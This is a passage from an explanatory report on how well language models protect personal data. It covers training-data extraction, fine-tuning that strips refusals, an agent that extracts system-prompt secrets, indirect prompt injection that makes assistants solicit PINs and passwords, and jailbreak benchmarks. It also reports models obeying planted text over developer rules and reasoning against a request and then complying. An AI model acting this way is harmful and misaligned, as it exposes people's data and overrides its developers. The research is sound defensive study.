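where the sum runs over every token the model could choose. If a model gave each of ten digits the same probability, the entropy would be 3.3 bits. If it gave one digit a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally, the entropy would be 0.8 bits. The new attack searches for input that keeps entropy high. For chat models, the researchers added fine-tuning designed to weaken the assistant behaviour.

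They ran 500 prompts per model and searched the outputs for 50-token sequences that matched public training datasets exactly or with up to ten wrong tokens. The original repetitive task produced no matches from any of the three chat models. The table compares the new attack with their version of Nasr and colleagues' fine-tuning attack.

| Chat model | Earlier fine-tuning attack, exact | New attack, exact | New attack, up to ten tokens wrong |
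|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the 18.8%, but exact matches are a better guide for personal data, because a phone number with even one wrong digit is somebody else's, whereas a paragraph with ten wrong tokens is still recognisable. The highest exact-match rate was 6.0%, or 30 outputs. Ko and colleagues did not count the personal data in these outputs, but describe the copied text as mostly factual summaries, software metadata and formal institutional writing.

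The attack also needs the model's weights, so the version described would not work through a chat window. The researchers suggest a simpler version might work on commercial models that customers can pay to fine-tune, but they did not test this.

### Thin layer or real protection?

Many of these results suggest that safety training leaves personal data in the model and that the refusals it teaches are easy to undo. After $3 of fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 emitted more training text than the related model that had never had chat training. Cooper, who co-wrote both versions of Nasr and colleagues' paper, considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. In Nakka and colleagues' study, simple classifiers could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse, before it wrote anything. This is consistent with refusal being partly separate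 from the data the model has stored, but a model might also refuse more often about people it has stored less data about.

Evidence also suggests that safety training protects people in practice. The repetitive task worked well on one model, and OpenAI filtered it within months. The stronger attacks need either a fine-tuning service or the weights, which most people who type a name into a chatbot lack or wouldn't know how to use. Even under these attacks, the chat models leaked less than their base models. In Nasr and colleagues' test, 3.71% of the outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model contained copied text, compared with 9.64% for the base model. In Ko and colleagues' test, the rates were 3.0% and 22.2%.

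That gap may exist because safety training erased some of the memorised text, or because the attacks failed to reach it. Nasr and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and think stronger attacks might recover more. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) offers some support for erasure. Fine-tuning models that write computer code considerably reduced how much pre-training data the researchers could extract, although further passes over the new data reduced it little more. But they measured this by giving the models the start of a training example and checking the continuation, and the same kind of test missed text that ChatGPT still held.

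Results from newer commercial models fit both views. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows how much of the book each model produced almost word for word.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before the model complied | Share of the book extracted |
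|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but had memorised nearly the entire book, so its refusals were not evidence of what its weights contained. GPT-4.1 took twenty times as many attempts and then refused to continue after the first chapter, which is a substantial obstacle. The table can't be used to rank the models, because it gives one run per model, with different settings for each. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the web contains many copies of it. Most of the researchers' experiments with other books extracted 10% or less, and a phone number from one choir's page would be even less exposed.

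There is strong evidence that models from 2023 to 2025 kept much of their memorised text through safety training. The evidence that they kept many private people's details is weaker, because most of these studies counted copied text of any kind. Safety training does protect against attackers who can only send and read text, but it does little against those who can retrain the model. The protection is also hard to rely on, because one newly discovered attack can remove it. ChatGPT's measured rate of 0.02% was accurate for ordinary prompts, but it could not be used to predict that a different prompt would raise the rate 150-fold.

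A refusal that holds up against thousands of attempts may be enough if Ines wants to keep strangers from getting her number out of a chatbot. But it does not fulfill a request to the company to delete her data. If the company later releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

### What would settle the question for current models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper and the most recent attempt to measure this, reports fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and then extracting up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, which can give away their wording. The researchers also generated a hundred outputs for every excerpt, or about a hundred times as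 much text as the book, and had no control test to show how many short matches would occur by chance.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, so fine-tuning still brings out some memorised text in these models. The paper does not establish how much. Newer models have replaced all three.

A better test would follow known personal data through every stage of training. A company could add records of invented people to its pre-training data, some once and some many times, and measure how many the base model reproduces. It could measure again after safety training, and again after fine-tuning the chat model on unrelated text. A control model trained without the records would go through the same steps. If the fine-tuned chat model produced the records about as often as the base model had, safety training would only have hidden them. If it produced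 them no more often than the control did, they would seem to be gone, though a different attack might still extract them.

To measure how well refusals protect personal data, the company would also need to let outside attackers try to extract it for months with only the access customers have, and publish how much each verified record cost the attackers. If that cost stayed high, it would be good evidence that the data is protected, regardless of what the weights contain.

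Outsiders can run the first of these tests on open models, but not on the leading commercial ones, because they have neither the base models nor control over the training data. Nasr and colleagues concluded that auditing GPT-3.5's base model might not have been difficult, but OpenAI had never released it.

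## Do models protect personal data placed in their context?

When personal data are in the context, the model has to determine who is allowed to receive them. Suppose a letting agent pastes Ines Kovar's rental application into an office assistant that outside contractors also use. The agent is allowed to see her phone number, but the contractors are not, even if they ask exactly the same question.

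*Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a case where repeating personal data would clearly violate someone's privacy. A parent asks a medical assistant what to do about a son's cough. The software searches a database for the two patient records that best match the question and passes them to the model with the question. The model uses the records to write better advice, but the parent never sees them and has no right to. If the model repeats a sentence from one of them, it gives a patient's data to a stranger. Many tests of this kind of privacy don't involve anyone who lacks the right to see the data, so their results need to be interpreted differently.

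### A ranking that exists only in the weights

Developers often try to control disclosure with a rule in the system prompt, such as one to keep customers' details private. The rule works only if the model still follows it when a user asks for the opposite, so companies train models to rank instructions by source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and retrieved documents. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) traces this training to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, who found that models often gave a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority. They also found that training on examples of conflicting instructions made the models more robust.

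The ranking is a learned habit. For each token it might write next, a model calculates

*p*(token | system prompt, documents, user's messages, reply so far).

Everything after the bar reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins. The same weights process all of it, and a phone number anywhere in the sequence can make the same digits more likely in the reply. Training lowers that probability in situations like those in the training examples, but nothing in the model's structure sets it to zero. A file server, by contrast, checks a person's account before it opens a file, so rewording a request doesn't help someone who lacks permission. The markers help less than they appear to, because models partly infer a passage's source from its style, according to later work that Serpa and colleagues cite.

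The ranking only determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow. If the system prompt has no rule about personal data, there is no conflict, and a model that ranks instructions perfectly will still do what the user asks. The markers also don't show which user is typing. The letting agent and the contractor have the same rank, so the model could treat them differently only if it had a rule about who may see rental applications and reliable information about who is asking.

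### Six tasks on the same kind of document

The broadest recent test is the privacy part of SSP-Bench. Deniz and colleagues put invented personal details into legal and medical documents, combined the documents with six tasks to make 5,000 prompts, and ran these on 24 models. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained an exact copy of any targeted detail.

| Task | Average leak rate | Lowest of the 24 models | Highest | GPT-5 mini |
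|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 56.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Context extraction (asking for details in the text) | 89.7% | 53.4% | 99.0% | 84.3% |
| Summary | 88.6% | 54.3% | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| Indirect inference | 71.8% | 20.3% | 100.0% | 20.3% |
| Redaction | 40.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Database request | 14.9% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 0.0% |

The paper calls the model in the last column GPT-5, but its appendix identifies the model as the smaller GPT-5 mini. Likewise, its "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest overall safe rate, 53.9%. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had the lowest, 6.6%.

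That ceiling of 53.9% depends a lot on the mix of tasks. The six tasks count about equally, so a model that never leaked in the redaction and database tasks, and did the other four exactly as asked, would have a safe rate of only 33.3%. To score much higher, it has to leave people's details out of paraphrases and summaries that it may not have been asked to anonymise. By the exact-match rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 left them out of about 45% of these texts.

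Exact matching accounted for some of that. Deniz and colleagues also had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge every answer, looking for reworded or reformatted details as well. The two methods agreed on 94.3% of the answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5's safe rate fell from 53.9% to 44.4% because it had often reprinted the details in a new layout, in one case by adding hyphens to a phone number. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safe rate under the judge, at 52.1%. The two methods ranked the top models differently, but under both, no model withheld the data much more than half the time.

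### Was there anything to keep secret?

Safety training teaches models to refuse requests that look dangerous. Deniz and colleagues argue that models comply with a request to reword a patient record because it looks like harmless office work, but refuse a structured database query because it resembles the sort of thing a privacy policy covers.

Results from another part of SSP-Bench, which measured how models handle harmful requests, fit this account. The small Qwen3.5 model with the worst privacy score responded safely to 98.6% of these requests, and gpt-oss-120b scored 99.4% on harmful requests but 33.1% on privacy. Learning to refuse harmful requests hasn't led these models to withhold personal data by default.

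The sample prompts in the paper's appendix suggest a simpler explanation for the difference between tasks. In the two tasks with the lowest average leak rates, the examples tell the model to keep personal data out of its answer. In the database example, the system prompt tells the model to follow a strict privacy policy and not to disclose personal data to any third party. In the redaction example, the user asks the model to remove all personal information. In the context extraction example, by contrast, the system prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, and the user supplies a medical message and asks for a detail from it.

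The database example differs from the context extraction example in format, but it also contains a rule that could account for the result on its own. This undercuts the claim that only the framing varies between tasks. Deniz and colleagues describe the paraphrased records as confidential. They quote one paraphrase request, "rewrite this patient record in your own words", which has no mention of confidentiality. But they don't print a complete prompt, including the system prompt, for any paraphrase, summary or inference task, so the paper doesn't establish whether the models had any indication that the records were confidential.

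A paraphrase is also probably not a leak when the person who asks for it supplied the text. Suppose the letting agent pastes in Ines's application and asks for a tidier version. The agent already had her number, so nobody has extracted anything, and a version without her name and number would be useless to the agent. Much of the 93.9% probably comes from models doing the task correctly.

The same output becomes a leak if someone other than the user supplied the text or will read the result. A contractor might ask for a paraphrase of an application that he isn't allowed to open. A clerk might have the assistant summarise patients' letters for a public report and not notice that the names are still there. The prompt can be the same in these cases as in the harmless one. The result is therefore still useful for showing that, without a rule, nearly all of these models will pass on whatever personal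 data a document contains.

A better experiment would run all six tasks with and without the confidentiality rule and vary whether the person asking had supplied the document. If adding the rule cut the leak rate for paraphrases from 93.9% to about 15%, the rule would explain most of the gap. If the rate hardly changed, Deniz and colleagues would be right that how the task looks matters more.

The database results show that a rule can work well against a plain request. Half of the 24 models leaked in fewer than 2% of cases. The average was 14.9% because a few models did very badly, the worst being a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at 84.9%. But the tests used fixed prompts, which didn't change when a model refused.

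### An attacker who keeps trying

Serpa and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker does adapt. They targeted the 363 models that accept and return text on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it to anyone in any form. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code by sending ordinary user messages. An attack succeeded only if a reply contained the exact code.

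The agent obtained it from 296 of the 363 models (82%), failed with 50, and could not test the other 17 through text. Without those 17, the success rate is 86%. In at least 268 of the 296 successes, the conversation that worked was a single message, though earlier conversations with the same model had often failed.

Several models appear in both this audit and SSP-Bench. GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 each leaked data in only 0.1% of SSP-Bench's database requests, yet both revealed the code in this audit. A very low leak rate against fixed prompts therefore seems to be poor evidence of how well a model will resist a persistent attacker. GPT-5 mini leaked in none of the database requests and did not reveal the code, but it repeated personal data in 93.4% of paraphrases. This suggests that it withholds data fairly reliably when instructed to, but not otherwise. One model in two quite different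 studies can't prove this, but the results are what one would expect if the instruction mattered more than the format.

Serpa and colleagues acknowledge limits that matter for personal data. The secret in their audit was a meaningless string, and a model might be more guarded with something it recognises as a medical record or a card number. The audit didn't test this, so the 82% isn't an estimate of how often models leak personal data.

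It is also not a rate for models in general. The catalogue lists what one service offered on 6 October 2026, including old models and small ones built for role-play, and some models appear several times. GPT-4o has four entries, not counting those for its smaller version, and the agent got the code from all four. Each entry counts equally, regardless of how many people use it.

The audit also counts a model as having failed after one successful attack. The researchers didn't repeat each attack a fixed number of times, so a model that would reveal a code once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one that would reveal it every time. The agent also put different amounts of effort into different models, because it moved on as soon as it had a code.

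Resisting these attacks is some evidence that a model is safe, though it isn't proof either. After extracting codes from the easier models, the agent and the researcher held about 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models and obtained only one more code. More than half of the 50 models that still held out are from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These developers have apparently made the ranking of instructions much harder to override, at least for this kind of secret and an attacker of this skill.

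For most of the catalogue, a rule in the system prompt is not enough to protect anything an attacker badly wants. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt and to enforce important restrictions with ordinary software outside the model. For the letting agency, that software would check whether a contractor may see Ines's application before passing the text to the model, because the model can't reveal a number that isn't in its context or weights.

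### Personal data in written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Personal data, such as a name, can appear several times in these steps even when the final answer leaves it out.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Safer Reasoning Traces* that asking models to write out their reasoning step by step greatly increased leakage. They gave six models invented personal data of eleven types, from names and job titles to credit card numbers. They then asked for the data back, either with a plain question or with an instruction to write out the reasoning step by step before answering. They ran 100 tests for each combination of model, data type and type of request.

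| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

In one extreme case, Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in 1 of 100 tests with the plain question and in all 100 with the step-by-step request. Even with the step-by-step request, the models revealed riskier data less often. Averaged over all six models, they revealed names in 97.3% of tests, social security numbers in 68.3% and credit card numbers in 41.8%.

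The study has the same weakness as SSP-Bench's paraphrase task, and it is easier to see here. In the printed prompts, the user tells the model "my email is", followed by an address, describes the scenario as fictional, and later asks what the address was. A model that answers has done nothing wrong, because it is giving the address back to the person who supplied it. Ahrend and colleagues say their assistant operates under a policy against restating personal data, but the prompts they print contain no such rule.

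The reasoning also may not explain the whole increase of 34 percentage points. The step-by-step prompt asked for a fixed format, with one field for the steps and another for the final answer, so a model that followed the format had to state the item. The plain prompt had no such field. The researchers counted a leak if the item appeared in either the reasoning or the answer, so the totals don't show which of the two revealed it.

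A second experiment varied how many tokens five of the models could use for reasoning. The leak rate was 38.9% with reasoning switched off, 57.3% with a limit of 138 tokens, and 67.3% with a limit of 1,035. The increase between the two limits came entirely from o3, which went from 0% to 56.7%, partly because a low limit often cut its responses short. The other four models leaked about as much at both limits, so whether a model reasons in writing seems to matter more than how long it reasons.

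SSP-Bench has a better example of the problem, because the user had asked the model to remove the data. Given a legal question to redact, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model first listed the names it had found, in reasoning the user could see, then returned the question with a placeholder for each name. Exact matching counted the response as a leak, while the judge model counted it as safe.

This helps explain why redaction results differ so sharply between models. Ten of the 24 models left a targeted item in fewer than 2% of their responses, while all five Qwen3.5 models did so in more than 99%. Without those five, the average falls from 40.6% to 25.0%. But visible reasoning may be only part of the explanation. The judge raised the 27-billion-parameter model's overall safe rate by only about 4 points, whereas marking all of its redaction responses safe would have raised it by almost 17.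 Either many of the final texts still contained personal data, or the judge often counted the reasoning against the model too.

How much harm this does depends on who can read the reasoning. Some companies hide it from users. In Ahrend and colleagues' tests, o3 replied 35% of the time that it could not share its internal reasoning. The reasoning may still be stored in logs, where a developer investigating a fault could read it. A company that has its assistant redact Ines's application and sends on only the final text has protected her details from the recipient, but if it also keeps the reasoning, it has made another copy of them.

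### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

In the tests so far, only the person typing could be the attacker. Indirect prompt injection also lets outsiders attack, by planting instructions in web pages, emails or files that the assistant will read. Serpa and colleagues list two real cases. In 2024, security researchers showed that a message in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack could make its AI assistant leak data from a user's private channels. In 2025, other researchers planted a bug report on GitHub, where programmers store code, and it led an assistant to publish a developer's private data. Assistants are supposed to give retrieved text the lowest priority, but in both cases it overrode what the user wanted.

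Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VORTEXPIA*, studied a variant in which the assistant collects data it doesn't yet have. The planted text misleads the model about what the user has already shared and tells it to ask for those details. When a user brings a maths problem, the assistant then also asks for a phone number or a medical history. The attacker needs no access to the system prompt or the model's weights.

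The researchers tried this on six open models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. They used three sets of maths problems and one set of cryptography questions. Every model's system prompt included a developer instruction not to request private information, which directly conflicted with the planted instruction. The models often followed the planted instruction anyway, and the attack scored 90.9% on Qwen2.5 72B.

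That figure is easy to misread, because it isn't the share of attacks that worked. Two judge models gave each reply a score between 0 and 1 that reflected how many personal questions it contained, how sensitive they were, and how likely a user would be to answer. The reported success rate is the average of those scores:

success rate = sum of all scores / (number of replies × number of judges).

A set of replies that all contained mildly intrusive questions could therefore score as high as a mix of very intrusive replies and harmless ones. One of the two judges was Qwen2.5 72B, which was also the model with the highest score. The judges disagreed widely when Cui and colleagues attacked DeepSearch, a publicly available research assistant, with one averaging 65.8% and the other 97.8%.

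A more concrete measure was the share of the attacker's chosen questions that the assistant asked. When the list had thirteen items, including bank card PINs and email passwords, replies from two of the models asked for 87.2% of them on average. Evaluator models counted the requests and people checked the counts, so this is firmer evidence that the planted text can override the system prompt.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gives some idea of how the ranking fails. When a planted instruction contradicted a developer's rule, the model went back and forth, writing that it was "stuck" and "in a bind". Cui and colleagues found cases in which a model explicitly rejected the request for personal data in its reasoning but asked for the data anyway in its final answer. In the Qwen3.5 redaction example, the personal data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A monitor that reads only the reasoning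 or only the answer would therefore miss one of these failures.

The study provides less evidence about whether anyone would lose data in practice, because no real users took part. Cui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people often gave personal details to chatbots designed to elicit them, but a person who has just asked about a triangle may well be unwilling to answer a question about a bank card PIN. The attacker also has to obtain the answer. Cui and colleagues suggest that this could happen if the developer trains a later version of the model on the conversation and the attacker then extracts the details from its weights. They tested neither step, and a detail that appears in a single conversation is among the hardest to extract.

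## Do newer models resist better than older ones?

Newer models usually withhold personal data in their context somewhat better than the models they replaced. The improvement is uneven, and for one pair of models it becomes a decline when the tester counts leaks differently. Evidence about data in the weights is much more limited, and it is mixed.

The most direct comparison comes from SSP-Bench, in which Deniz and colleagues gave models six tasks on documents containing invented personal details. The table shows how the safe rate changed between earlier and later models from the same company, measured both by exact matching and by the judge model. It also gives the models' privacy scores from aiXamine, a leaderboard that uses fixed, public tests.

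| Older and newer model | aiXamine, fixed test | SSP-Bench, exact matching | SSP-Bench, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 mini | 91.1% → 69.4% | 47.0% → 52.5% | 46.8% → 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% → 78.7% | 52.0% → 53.9% | 52.1% → 44.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 68.2% → 69.6% | 25.4% → 45.3% | 28.1% → 44.5% |
| Grok 3 mini → Grok 4 Fast | 67.4% → 68.4% | 34.5% → 45.5% | 36.0% → 46.4% |
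| Grok 4 Fast → Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.4% → 68.2% | 45.5% → 40.2% | 46.4% → 42.3% |

By exact matching, four of the five changes are improvements. The largest, for Google's Gemma models, hardly depends on the scoring method. The smallest, for Claude, could be due to chance, since with 5,000 prompts each score can vary randomly by about 1.4 points either way. Under the judge model, which also detects reformatted details, Claude's change is a fall of almost 8 points. Grok improved, then lost about half of the gain in the next version.

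Two tasks account for about three-quarters of the overall improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The leak rate fell from 71.4% to 0.5% when the task was to redact a document, and from 17.5% to 0.1% for database requests. The sample prompts for both tasks tell the model to protect personal data, so Gemma 4 seems to be much better at following such instructions. It still repeated personal details in 96.5% of paraphrases, compared with 100% for Gemma 3, though many of these may not be real leaks.

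Nearly all of the GPT gain came from one task, indirect inference, where the leak rate fell from 52.6% to 20.3%. GPT-4o already leaked in fewer than 1% of redaction tasks and database requests, which left almost no room for improvement. The newer Claude model left personal details out of many more paraphrases and summaries than the older one, but its leak rate rose from 36.4% to 66.6% for indirect inference and from 0.0% to 7.6% for database requests. For a developer who relies on a privacy rule in the system prompt, the increase for database requests matters most.

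The newer OpenAI models did better against an attacker that adapts, which is a harder test. Serpa and colleagues' agent extracted a secret code from GPT-4o but not from GPT-5 mini or GPT-6 Astra, though a code is not personal data.

Differences in size make all these comparisons harder to interpret. GPT-4o was OpenAI's full-size model, while GPT-5 mini is the smaller version of its successor. Size clearly matters within the Gemma 3 family, but larger models aren't consistently safer or less safe. By exact matching, the safe rates were 29.8% with 1 billion parameters, 23.9% with 4 billion, 37.5% with 12 billion and 25.4% with 27 billion. This spread is wider than most of the gaps between generations. Gemma 4 31B improved by 20 points over the 27-billion-parameter model, but by only 8 over the 12-billion-parameter one.

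A model can also score well because it is bad at the task. When the prompt asked for a detail from a document, the smallest Gemma 3 model had the lowest leak rate of all 24 models, at 53.4%. It also gave by far the most wrong answers on a separate test of factual questions, so it may often have failed to find the right detail.

### Why the fixed test can show the opposite

The two tests' results differ most for GPT, whose score fell 22 points on the fixed test but rose 5.5 on SSP-Bench. aiXamine describes its test of PII awareness as 560 queries requesting sensitive information, taken from an earlier benchmark, TrustLLM. The score is the share of responses in which the model refuses to disclose that information. The testers run the queries both with and without a privacy policy in the system prompt. The leaderboard's privacy score may also include other tests, and its GPT-5 entry may not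 be the mini version that Deniz and colleagues used.

The fixed test therefore mainly measures whether a model refuses a direct request, while SSP-Bench measures whether personal details appear in its finished work. A new model can refuse fewer direct requests than its predecessor but leave more names out of its summaries.

GPT's refusal score fell from 91.1% to 69.4%, which could mean that the newer model protects data less well or that it is better at recognising when there is nothing to protect. If half of the queries came with a policy forbidding disclosure and half had no policy, a model that refused only the first half would score 50%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, even if the person asking had every right to the information. Separate scores for queries with and without a policy would show which explanation is right.

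Another weakness of public tests is that their questions can end up in training data. A model trained on them may have learned to handle those prompts without becoming more careful in general. But this would tend to raise the scores of newer models, so it can't explain why GPT's score fell.

It also probably isn't the main reason why every model scored lower on SSP-Bench. The privacy prompts in SSP-Bench are only partly new, because the software inserts new invented details into existing documents and applies the same six tasks each time. The biggest difference from the fixed test is the tasks, which change the ranking as well as the scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came second of 14 models on the fixed test and eleventh on SSP-Bench. When Deniz and colleagues repeated their own test with new details, the ranking barely changed.

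### Jailbreak studies disagree about progress

Studies of jailbreaks cover more models and a longer period, but they test harmful requests in general, such as help with cybercrime. They are weak evidence about personal data, because resistance to harmful requests and resistance to data extraction can change independently. On SSP-Bench's harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 68.0% for GPT-4o to 96.9% for GPT-5 mini, a much larger gain than the one for privacy. The share fell from 99.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 93.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

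*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of progress. It tested 11 known jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on eight GPT models and four Llama models. An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the harmful intent and gave a complete answer, which excludes replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within the same model family.

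These results have two weaknesses as evidence of better protection. Some smaller models appeared safe because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks, as may have happened with the smallest Gemma 3 model on SSP-Bench. The attack methods were also public, so developers of later models could have trained against them, and resistance to these methods may not extend to new ones.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no steady improvement in a larger test of 49 models and 19 attack methods. The newer models varied more than the older ones, and some Qwen3 models were easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5. Attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, but more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The researchers conclude that safety depends on deliberate work by the developer and doesn't follow from a model being newer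 or larger.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a model family can improve from version to version even if new models on average do not. Huang and colleagues tested only GPT and Llama, while Shen and colleagues included developers whose safety training differs much more.

Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks remained hard to stop in some categories of harm, including privacy, even with added defences. However, a judge model rated the privacy answers on how harmful they were, and an answer could get the top rating without containing any real person's data.

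### Gemma's third generation was easier to jailbreak

A newer model can also resist attacks less well than an older one in the same family. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Gemma with software that evolves its own jailbreaks. The software starts with 400 harmful requests, combines them with strategies such as role-play and encodings such as Base64, and keeps the most successful attack for each combination over 200 rounds. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the response as harmful and not a refusal.

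| Generation | Parameters | Successful attacks after evolution | Original requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Mitra ran the evolution three times against each generation of Gemma. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs are too few to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The judge was also a small model. When a larger model reviewed 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful, it gave 34 of them the same label.

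Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests that adding this ability may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also processes images and was the hardest to jailbreak, so if image processing was the cause, Google was able to fix the problem. Mitra can't rule out other changes in training as the cause. The models also differ in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a new generation.

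Deniz and colleagues' results on harmful requests can't show whether newer models resist better, because two of their tables conflict. One gives safe rates of 85.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 80.0% for Gemma 4 31B, while the other gives 13.5% and 65.3%.

Mitra's most useful result for comparing generations is that attacks evolved against one Gemma generation rarely worked on an older or newer one, with success rates of 1.4% to 7.9%. Attacks evolved against Gemma 1 succeeded on it 21.3% of the time, while those evolved against later generations succeeded on it at most 7.9% of the time. The later attacks were poorly suited to Gemma 1, so their lower success rate doesn't show that the model is safer than the 21.3% suggests.

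A tester who collects attacks that work on an old model and tries them on its successor will tend to find an improvement, even if a new attack would work equally well on both. A fair comparison has to give the attacker the same time and effort against each model.

### Hidden instructions and Claude Opus 5

Newer models have improved most over their predecessors in resisting indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives results with written reasoning switched on and no added filters. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

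| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected attacks, chance of success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, successful attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer, successful attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Controlling a computer, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing, successful attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
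| Web browsing, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The size of the improvement in the coding results depends heavily on the measure. The share of successful attempts fell by more than a factor of twelve, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell by less than half. If an assistant had access to a folder containing Ines Kovar's rental application, the first measure would describe the risk from one planted instruction, and the second would describe the risk from an attacker who could try 200 times.

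Part of the coding improvement may also come from how Anthropic ran the test. The attacking software had learned from an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If attacks on Claude transfer between models as poorly as attacks on Gemma, Opus 5 had an advantage. Anthropic warns that tests based on known attacks can create a false sense of security, and it recently retired one such test because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

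Newer models didn't always do better. In the web-browsing test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model that is more capable in some respects. The collected attacks succeeded within 15 attempts almost as often on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) as on the older GPT-5.5 (20.8%).

None of these rates measures leaks of personal data alone. In some scenarios the attackers tried to steal private data, but in others they tried to delete files, take over systems or make payments. The company reports one combined figure.

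Filters around a model can also make a new version look more resistant than it is. In a different test, Anthropic measured attacks on its Chrome extension with and without such filters. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the old filters and 1.9% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 with improved filters. Without filters, the rate was 13.8% for both models, so the improvement came from the filters, and a developer who used the newer model without them would not have benefited.

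### Stronger refusals can hide more memorised data

Which model better protects the personal data in its weights depends on the attack. Nasr and colleagues' repetitive task worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, while their fine-tuning attack got both models to output text copied from their training data about equally often.

When Cheng and colleagues tried to collect professionals' contact details, however, GPT-4o gave nearly twice as many confirmed records as GPT-3.5. Newer models may have learned more such details, or they may be better at following the pattern of examples in the prompt. Most of the details were public, so the result doesn't show that the newer model was more likely to reveal private information.

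Two changes between generations can therefore pull in opposite directions. Larger models tend to memorise more, while better safety training makes them refuse more often. The number of people whose data an attacker obtains depends on both. Suppose an older model has memorised 2% of a set of phone numbers and answers half of all requests for them, while its successor has memorised 10% and answers one request in twenty. If refusals are unrelated to what each model has memorised, an attacker who asks for every number once will get

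0.02 × 0.5 = 1% from the older model, and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% from the newer one.

If somebody finds a jailbreak that removes refusals from both models, the attacker will get 2% of the numbers from the older model and 10% from the newer one, even though the newer one looks twice as safe. A tester who can only send ordinary requests could not predict this.

Changes in training data can instead make a newer model seem more resistant to extraction. OpenAI, for example, filters its training data to reduce personal information. If a filter removed the web page with Ines's number, a later model might fail to produce the number because it never learned it. That would protect her better than any refusal, but it wouldn't show how well the model protects the data it did learn.

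This affects any test that asks successive models about real people, but not SSP-Bench, where the details are invented and supplied to the model during the test. To separate the effects of filtering and refusal, a tester would need to know which records each model had trained on, and the leading companies don't publish this.

### What developers measure themselves

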